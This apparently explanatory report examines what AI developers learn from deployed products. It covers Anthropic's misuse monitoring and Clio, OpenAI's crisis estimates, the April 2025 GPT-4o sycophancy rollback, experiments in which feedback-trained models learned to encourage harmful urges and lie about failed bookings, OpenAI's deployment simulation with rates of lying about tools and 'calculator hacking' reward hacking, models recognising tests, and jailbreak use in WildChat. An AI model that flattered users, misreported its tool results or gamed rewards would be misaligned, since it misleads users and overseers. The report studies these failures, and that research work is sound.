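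Anthropic's biological filter aims to keep novices away from known weapons, and it confined one researcher working on dangerous bird flu to the company's weakest models. In two other cases it let through most of the work on new toxins, by design, because the same compounds could become medicines. These cases led Anthropic to decide that the only safe way to provide the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for vetted users. Anthropic therefore learned from open access that this part of its service should be a limited release, which is in tension with the case for wide release. A lab that had started with vetted biologists would have avoided the problem, but it would have had less evidence that the problem was real.

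Some lessons hardly arise without a public product. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and Anthropic says rival developers in China have done this with Claude without permission. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Google has seen campaigns of more than 100 million prompts against its own models. Anthropic argues that this is a safety problem because the copied abilities arrive without the original safeguards. It found no attempts against its Mythos models, which the public can't use. Anthropic is accusing its competitors, so its attributions deserve some caution. Even if they are all correct, Anthropic learned how to defend a public service from copying, which a lab that kept its model private would have little need to know.

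### How Clio studies use without exposing individual chats

Threat investigators read the conversations of accounts they suspect. A developer needs a different method to learn what everyone else is doing, one that can handle very large numbers of conversations and protects users' privacy. Anthropic's tool Clio does this in four steps.

1. A Claude model goes through each conversation and extracts a few facts about it, such as the topic, the language and the number of turns. Its instructions are to leave out names and other private details.
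2. Software converts each short description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups descriptions with similar numbers. Conversations about fixing a website end up together, even if they share few words.
3. Claude reads a selection of the descriptions in each group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details. Clio drops any group that contains too few users or conversations, and another automated check removes summaries that could identify someone.
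4. Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from a broad heading such as programming to narrower topics within it.

Analysts see only Clio's final output. Anthropic's researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. It recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy may be lower in practice, because artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones.

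Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation clearly broke the rules, but the pattern stood out once Clio had grouped them. Clio also exposed mistakes in the company's existing filters, which had flagged job applicants who uploaded résumés and fantasy game players who asked about fighting monsters, while missing some harmful material when users asked for a translation. To make these findings, Anthropic needed a varied public using a model on its own servers, but it did not need to charge them.

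The privacy rules limit what developers can learn from Clio about rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear about ten times in a million. If Clio requires more than ten conversations to form a group, it will hide those cases or put them in a larger group whose summary omits the failure. Clio is therefore good at finding common uses that nobody predicted, but much weaker at finding isolated failures. To find those, a developer must build a classifier for them, which requires somebody to suspect them already.

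### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment in a typical week. It worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians and measured real traffic using detailed descriptions it had written of what counted as a sign and how the model should reply. The approximate numbers in the last column are based on about 800 million weekly users, the figure Sam Altman gave that month.

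| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The user figure for suicide counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The figures do not count diagnoses, and they do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since many people have such thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot.

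OpenAI warned that rates this low are hard to measure. If its detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million users, more than the 700 per million that OpenAI counted as showing signs of psychosis or mania. The clinicians who compared how well different models had replied agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI also updated GPT-5, then its main model. It reported that, on a set of deliberately difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, the share of replies that met its standard rose from 27% to 92%. The share rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. The company estimated that unsatisfactory replies in real traffic had fallen by between 65% and 80%. It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs on future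 models before release. This is the best published example of the full cycle that OpenAI claims for deployment, in which real use leads to a better model and a lasting test, although the company wrote the standard, designed the test and marked the results itself.

Learning this required real users in distress, but far fewer than 800 million users in total. By the rule of three, a lab with 2,000 weekly users has a 95% chance that at least one shows explicit signs of suicidal planning, and about 4,300 users give the same chance for psychosis or mania. A lab would need roughly 140,000 users to measure the rate of psychosis or mania, the rarer of the two, to within about a fifth, assuming its detector worked and its users resembled ChatGPT's. A free service of moderate size could attract that many, and most ChatGPT users already pay nothing.

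It's also unclear how far monitoring prompted the work. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively, and two months before the figures appeared, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company.

### Conversations that weaken the user's judgement

In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues published a study of a less visible harm among users of Claude. They looked for conversations in which Claude might leave people less able to think and decide for themselves, which they called disempowerment. Claude could distort someone's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory. It could replace the person's own values, for instance by judging whether their partner is a bad person. Or it could lead the person to act against those values, for instance by writing an emotional message that they send unchanged.

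The sample was about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude's consumer site, which has free and paid accounts. An automated filter first removed purely technical exchanges, such as coding, where this harm is unlikely. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each kind of distortion, on a scale from none to severe, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ratings. Clio's approach let them study patterns without reading most of the conversations.

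About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The rate was about one in 2,100 for distorting value judgements and one in 6,000 for distorting actions. Milder potential was much more common, appearing in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. The problem was worst in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellbeing. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers couldn't say why.

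These findings measure potential harm, because a researcher who sees only a transcript usually can't tell whether the person believed the answer or sent the message. A few users returned to say that they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but people who are content with a distorted belief have no reason to write back. Claude also did the rating, so any blind spot it has about its own replies could affect the count, although the comparison with human readers reduces that risk.

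A red team would struggle to estimate these rates. Testers can invent a person who asks Claude to judge a marriage, but the harm depends on how much judgment real people hand over to the model, and they do so gradually, in ordinary life. A lab with real users could find examples without a large service. About 18,000 conversations would give a 95% chance of including at least one severe case of the rarest kind, and about 600,000 would be enough to measure its rate to within a fifth. The researchers also didn't need to know who was paying, and they learned nothing about Claude's business users from the consumer site.

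### What the published record leaves out

The companies decide which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable and novel it has found, and warns that they are not typical misuse. They are therefore good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but poor evidence of how often. The 832 banned accounts are also poor evidence of frequency, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many accounts it examined or how many hackers it missed. When a company reports more cases than the year before, misuse may have grown, the company's detectors may have improved, or its report may just be longer. Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions is more informative. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science, but Anthropic didn't say how much use it had searched in total.

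A company's records also cover only part of many operations. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was increasingly catching people who seemed to use several AI models, and its February 2026 report described a Chinese influence operator who did so. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and yet another to edit pictures. A developer can see its own model refuse a request without learning that a competitor's model later fulfilled it.

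Contracts that stop a developer from keeping business customers' data make misuse harder to catch. The virologists' platform hid its content through such a service, known as zero data retention, and its users kept reaching Claude that way after Anthropic had banned the accounts it could find. Anthropic now argues that developers must retain some data to offer advanced biological abilities safely. Until customers accept that, a lab could learn more per conversation from a free service whose users agree to have their conversations studied than from a large contract.

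The most important missing evidence is still a comparison with a lab that has a similar model but no product. Google's work suggests some of what such a lab could learn by other means. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on misuse of Gemini and on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's security firm, investigates for the victims. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) cites Mandiant's account of one break-in, in which a group of AI agents stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in about six hours. Google could have learned about that theft from the victims even if it had never sold an AI model.

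## User approval as a misleading safety signal

Developers can learn from reports of misuse what went wrong in real conversations. They can also train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Critics of commercial deployment object that training on these ratings can make a model less safe, because people often approve of answers that harm them or somebody else. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

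### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company usually updates a model. Staff first train it on good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

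OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified its rise.

A simplified example shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose the main signal takes two points off a reply for flattery, while users' ratings add one point. If the ratings carry a share $w$ of the total weight, flattery changes the reward by

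$$w - 2(1-w) = 3w - 2$$

Training discourages flattery when $w$ is below two thirds and encourages it when $w$ is above that. If users give flattery two points instead of one, the threshold falls to one half. OpenAI uses many more signals and has not published their weights.

OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good before release, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. The users seemed to like the new version, but the test was a weak check on the new reward signal, because a model trained to win thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them.

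OpenAI also asks experienced employees to talk to each new model before launch. Some said this one felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Despite these impressions, the company launched the update because its metrics were good and users in the test had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had realised that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the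 time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and said it would block launches over problems such as deception and poor personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and proposed an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it. It also said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

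The most useful warning before release came from employee testers, while user feedback favoured going ahead. A lab with no product could have employed the same testers, and it would have had no A/B result to weigh against their doubts. But the testers hadn't identified the problem either, so their unease alone might have delayed the release without revealing what was wrong.

### What a rating leaves out

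A thumbs-up records that an answer pleased one person at one moment. Someone who asks whether to send an angry letter to his sister may welcome the encouragement, rate the answer highly, and regret the letter a week later. His sister doesn't rate the answer, and if it persuaded him of something false about her, he may never find out.

Flattery was common enough in the April update for even a small test to contain many cases, but few people in the test recognised it as a failure. When people approve of a failure, they rate it highly, and collecting more ratings only makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

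*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of disempowerment, examined user ratings of more than 500,000 interactions with Claude. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted on a distorted judgement or sent a message that wasn't really their own, because these users often expressed regret. But it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. OpenAI's plan to weigh long-term satisfaction would help with the regretted messages but might do little about the false beliefs, since most of those users still held them.

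These ratings applied to whole conversations, and the researchers couldn't know how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Controlled experiments can answer that question. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version that took their side or one that did not. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

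In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from an online forum where readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read a single reply, which either sided with them or agreed with the readers, and the effects on their judgement were larger. In their messages to the other person, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence.

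The experiments probably exaggerate how much people prefer flattery to good advice. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report telling the unflattering model in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would like eight rounds of such criticism, and a sympathetic but candid adviser might have earned better ratings. There was no neutral version for comparison. The researchers asked participants whether they would come back but did not track whether they did.

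The participants, who received $4 each for about 20 minutes and were not customers, still preferred the model that agreed with them.

### Training a model on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a model on this kind of approval. They simulated the users because repeatedly releasing manipulative models to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They started with a small, already safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. In each round, this model talked to the users, another model rated its replies as those users would, and the researchers trained the first model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They wrote 28 kinds of scenario in four groups, with 128,000 opening prompts in all.

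| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | Encourage it, including violence or drug use |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim the booking had succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant first experience of it | Leave out the risks |
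| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which were up to three times as large as the Llama model.

Because not everyone who talks to a chatbot about a harmful urge wants encouragement, another version of the therapy scenario had only 2% of the simulated users reward it, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to identify the 2% from clues in the users' descriptions, and it encouraged their harmful urges while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which don't resemble those conversations, showed no difference from the original model.

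Two remedies only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour and sometimes made the model look better on the standard tests. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

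These results show what training on flawed approval can do, but not how often it does so in practice. The simulated users were cruder than real people, and Williams and colleagues admitted that the advice scenario was unrealistic because it assumed that users who tried the harmful thing would enjoy it. Their case depends on the 2% result, which requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers.

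Companies also pay people to rate answers, and a lab with no users would depend on these raters. Williams and colleagues think paid raters can be manipulated too, but they point out that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its reply. The model can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't target the gullible ones. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so their ratings are riskier to train on, whether or not they pay for the service.

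### Flattery without customers

Paid raters also like agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of data in which people compared pairs of answers for Anthropic. In that analysis, whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which one people preferred.

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training models on human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that this training often increases sycophancy, and that flaws in the feedback can lead a model to put agreement ahead of accuracy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that most of the sycophancy is present before preference training. They studied OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training. They tested whether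 each copy gave up a correct answer when the user objected, sided with the user's stated opinions, and flattered people who asked for personal advice.

Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and examples of good answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterward. Across nine comparisons, preference training raised the score in four, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four, and left one unchanged. The largest later increase came from a stage that rewards answers whose correctness a program can check, which doesn't involve anyone's approval. After that stage, OLMo 3's rate of siding with the user's opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

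The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built OLMo 3, so a lab can produce a sycophantic model without a commercial product. But the three models learned from published datasets, not from a constant stream of ratings by their own users. The finding therefore doesn't show that such ratings are harmless, and OpenAI's account suggests that adding them can make a model noticeably worse within a week.

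Careful use of preferences doesn't remove the problem either. Developers usually train a preference model to predict which answer people would prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick from larger and larger selections of them. The share of harmful answers picked barely changed as the selections grew. The preference model didn't reward harmful answers as strongly as the raw ratings suggested it might, but it didn't discourage them.

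### What wide use put right

OpenAI's small test had missed the fault, and wide use exposed it by the third day after the full release began. The company said it can't anticipate every problem through testing, and that real use helps reveal subtle ones such as a change in tone. It also learned how many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Employees testing a model would probably not have discovered this reliance.

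OpenAI mentioned early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and thanked the people who had spoken up, but it did not say which evidence convinced it. In a written complaint, a user can explain that the model praised a terrible idea, while a thumbs-down shows only that something was wrong. A developer can therefore learn from complaints and from reading conversations without making approval a training target. Ignoring ratings altogether would still lose information, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

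The correction was quick because the fault was obvious. Milder flattery had been present in deployed models for months without causing a withdrawal. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from before the April update, on 2,000 forum posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Bad behavior that affected only a vulnerable 2% of users might also go unnoticed for a long time, since the other 98% would have no reason to complain.

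A free service that trained on its users' ratings would have the same problem, and if it were popular enough, its users would also expose the worst cases. A grant-funded lab would also have a practical reason to use ratings, because they cost nothing to collect and paid raters are expensive.

### What payment adds

Companies that sell subscriptions need people to renew them, and companies that sell advertising need people to keep coming back. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little reason to reduce flattery, since it attracts users. Their evidence is the participants' stated wish to return. They did not study how companies make decisions, so their claim about developers is an inference, though a plausible one.

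OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o is more direct evidence that attached customers can influence what a company offers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users who had grown fond of the older model objected, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The restored version didn't include the April update, and its return doesn't show that OpenAI trained it to keep people attached. But a lab with no subscribers would have found it easier to leave the model switched off.

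Pressure to release quickly is harder to identify in the April episode. OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts and gave the update to everyone within two days, but it cited users' good response as the reason and mentioned neither revenue nor a deadline. A company that updates its product every few months has some incentive to release a version that its customers appear to like. A grant-funded lab that ran a popular free service might have made the same mistake, because the test results would have looked equally good.

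Commercial incentives can also work against flattery. OpenAI had a strong reason to withdraw the update quickly once users complained, because they could switch to a rival. Business customers may be better judges of a model's answers than people seeking advice about their private lives. A firm that uses a model to check its accounts loses money when the model agrees with a mistaken employee, and somebody will eventually notice. If so, a lab without a commercial product would find it hardest to attract the customers most likely to give honest feedback.

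## Simulations that compare private product data with public data

A developer can use old conversations to forecast how an unreleased model will behave, without asking anyone to rate them. It removes the old model's answer from a real exchange and has the new model reply instead. OpenAI now does this before some releases. Its researchers also ran the test on conversations that academics had collected through a free service, and compared both sets of forecasts with what later happened on ChatGPT. This is the most direct published comparison between a company's private data and a public substitute.

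### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described the method, which they call deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). All eleven authors work at OpenAI. Two of them, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, earlier ran the experiments that trained models on simulated users' approval. The method has five steps.

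1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete everything after it. Software has already removed names and account details.
2. The new model answers that message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued.
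4. Another AI model, the grader, follows fixed instructions to check every answer for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers that it marks as bad is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with it and compare the result with the forecast.

Suppose someone asked ChatGPT four questions about a tax return. The researchers might cut the conversation after the third question and have the new model answer it. The person isn't there to reply, so the simulation can't show how they would have reacted to the new answer, or how a long conversation with the new model would have drifted. In preliminary tests, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts.

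They applied the method to the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

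The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, conversations with OpenAI's own staff, and any conversation with an attached file. They also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The main forecasts therefore included almost none of the business and agentic use that seemed most likely to provide lessons only a paid product supplies. The researchers also did not separate subscribers from free users. Their results show the value of a large set of private conversations, but provide very little evidence about whether it matters that some of the users paid.

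### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues measured error as a ratio. If $r_1$ is the forecast rate and $r_2$ the real one, the error is

$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 10 cases per 100,000 answers when the real rate is 15, or 15 when it is 10. Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases, the forecast and real rates had a 0.91 correlation on a logarithmic scale.

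That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are always hundreds of times more common than others and OpenAI could have learned which ones from its previous model. A harder test is whether the simulation can predict how failure rates change from one model to the next.

OpenAI's existing method, "Challenging Prompts", tests models on real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These tests cover nine of the 20 categories. In 13 cases, the real rate of misbehaviour in one of the nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). The sample is small, and nine of the cases come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers analysed in hindsight. Three of the cases that Challenging Prompts missed were on extremist content,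 where it found no failures in any of the models and so could not indicate a change. Including smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Both methods rely on data from OpenAI's users, so the comparison doesn't show how well tests written without such data would have done.

The researchers also compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simple guess that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but by the statistical measure the researchers had chosen in advance, it did no better overall. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much, so it can't tell which of the simulation's forecasts to trust.

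A selection of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers, shows how uneven they were:

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
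| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, but it did not predict that the model would encourage emotional reliance more than twice as often. OpenAI had begun testing for this kind of harm after its trouble with ChatGPT users in distress.

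The simulation's worst error was in forecasting calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. The simulation predicted that the behaviour would become about six times rarer, but it became three times more common, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21.

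To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. The simulation did not reproduce the real rates, as a perfect one would have. They suspect the main cause was generating the answers with different software from the kind that runs the real service, which they say they have since corrected. Using old conversations caused much less error. If the simulated conditions had matched the real ones perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5. This suggests that, for a lab with no product, careful engineering is at least as important as having the latest conversations.

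The method's best result also involved calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found that their automated audit would have caught it before release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT conversations over the period. They call the result limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages.

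### What the researchers registered in advance

Williams and colleagues published their GPT-5.4 forecasts and statistical tests in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before the model came out, which is unusually good practice for an AI company. After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They then found and corrected two mistakes in their comparison figures, both of which had made the simulation look better.

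The team made only the March forecasts before release, and those forecasts did not beat either rival by a statistically significant margin. The April forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts ($p = 0.006$), but the margin shrank after the corrections ($p = 0.047$), and the researchers caution against treating the corrected result as confirmation. The simulation never significantly beat the guess that nothing would change.

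So a company with hundreds of millions of users could use its own recent data to forecast ordinary failures, usually to within a factor of about two but occasionally with a much larger error. An outside lab would have to match that standard, which is not very high.

### Models that recognise a test

Real conversations also appeal to testers because models often notice when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed, the test result is misleading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

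Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, 5.12% of simulated ones, and 98.9% to 100% of those from six groups of ordinary tests. The ordinary tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 labelled as tests were mostly from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

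GPT-5.2 may be able to spot a test when asked but not think about being tested while working. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones, and 26.8% of a set of tests designed to tempt the model into scheming against its developers.

Oddly, the simulated rate is lower than the real one. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models tend to suspect a test when something unexpected happens, such as a tool returning an error or a file having changed since the model last read it. A simulation without realistic tools contains fewer such surprises.

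Any lab with real conversations could gain this advantage, even if the users didn't pay. Old public conversations might work less well, because the model may recognise them from training. OpenAI's researchers measured awareness only with their private data, so their results don't show how large that problem is.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

A chat model needs only the conversation so far to respond, but a coding agent also acts on files, servers and websites that keep changing. If an unreleased agent acted on the real ones, it could cause the damage that the simulation is supposed to forecast.

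Williams and colleagues simulated tool use using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex. An AI model stood in for the tools and made up the result of each command. To make the results realistic, the researchers gave this model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. They then asked another model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%.

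This is encouraging for a lab without a product, because the sessions came from the developer's own staff. But OpenAI has many programmers who use its agents all day, and a small research lab would collect such sessions much more slowly. The researchers also did not test whether staff sessions can forecast how an agent will behave for customers, whose tasks, habits and security arrangements differ from OpenAI's.

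### WildChat, a million conversations from a free service

The public data in OpenAI's comparison comes from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). From April 2023 to May 2024, the project gave anyone free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree to the collection of their conversations and then confirm in a separate window that the researchers could publish them. The project collected about a million conversations in 68 languages, from roughly 205,000 internet addresses. The researchers came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, and had funding from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

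Although the service was free, it attracted many people who wanted to break its rules. Automated filters marked more than 10% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. Seven well-known jailbreaks, texts that people copy from the internet to get past a model's restrictions, appeared nearly 10,000 times. The most effective one got a toxic answer 71% of the time. Zhao and colleagues could even see the effect of an OpenAI safety improvement from outside the company, as the share of toxic answers dropped sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023.

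WildChat's users were not typical. Zhao and colleagues note that visitors to Hugging Face are likely to work with computers, and that an anonymous service may attract people who want to say things they wouldn't say under their own names. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that some users may have come from poorer backgrounds or from countries where ChatGPT is banned.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later and larger edition of WildChat, WildChat-4.8M, with conversations from about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active ones. Over six months of 2024, simple factual lookups made up about half or more of Copilot use, but in WildChat they fell from about a third of use to a sixth. The later edition also contains many near-identical requests that appear to come from automated programs. *Quantifying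 the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives an idea of the scale, since its filter for repeated phrases left about 248,000 English conversations out of just over a million. A free service can therefore collect many more conversations without its data becoming much more informative.

WildChat was free to its users, but its chatbots ran on OpenAI's models through the company's API, and the team shut down the GPT-4 version from July to October 2023 for budget reasons. Many visitors probably came because GPT-4 was one of the best models in the world and normally cost money. WildChat is good evidence that researchers can collect useful conversations without customers of their own, but weaker evidence that a lab could attract similar users with a model it had built itself, unless that model was also among the best.

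### How the public data compared

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. They graded the answers as before and compared the failure rates with those on ChatGPT after release. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. For a failure that really happens 20 times in 100,000 answers, the average error would give a forecast of about 8 or 49 from WildChat, and about 11 or 35 from ChatGPT conversations. The private ChatGPT data gave better forecasts, and the difference was statistically significant, but a developer would make much the same decisions about most failures with either forecast.

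In 63.9% of cases, simulations with WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but not reliable enough for any single decision.

In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations about as often as it had on ChatGPT. The WildChat conversations ended at least 18 months before GPT-5.1 existed, but the behaviour came from the model, so old requests were enough to bring it out. A lab with GPT-5.1 and no users could therefore have seen the one new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in this period. However, Sheahan and Carroll already had a description of the behaviour to give their grader, and they don't report whether an open-ended audit of the WildChat answers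 would have discovered it.

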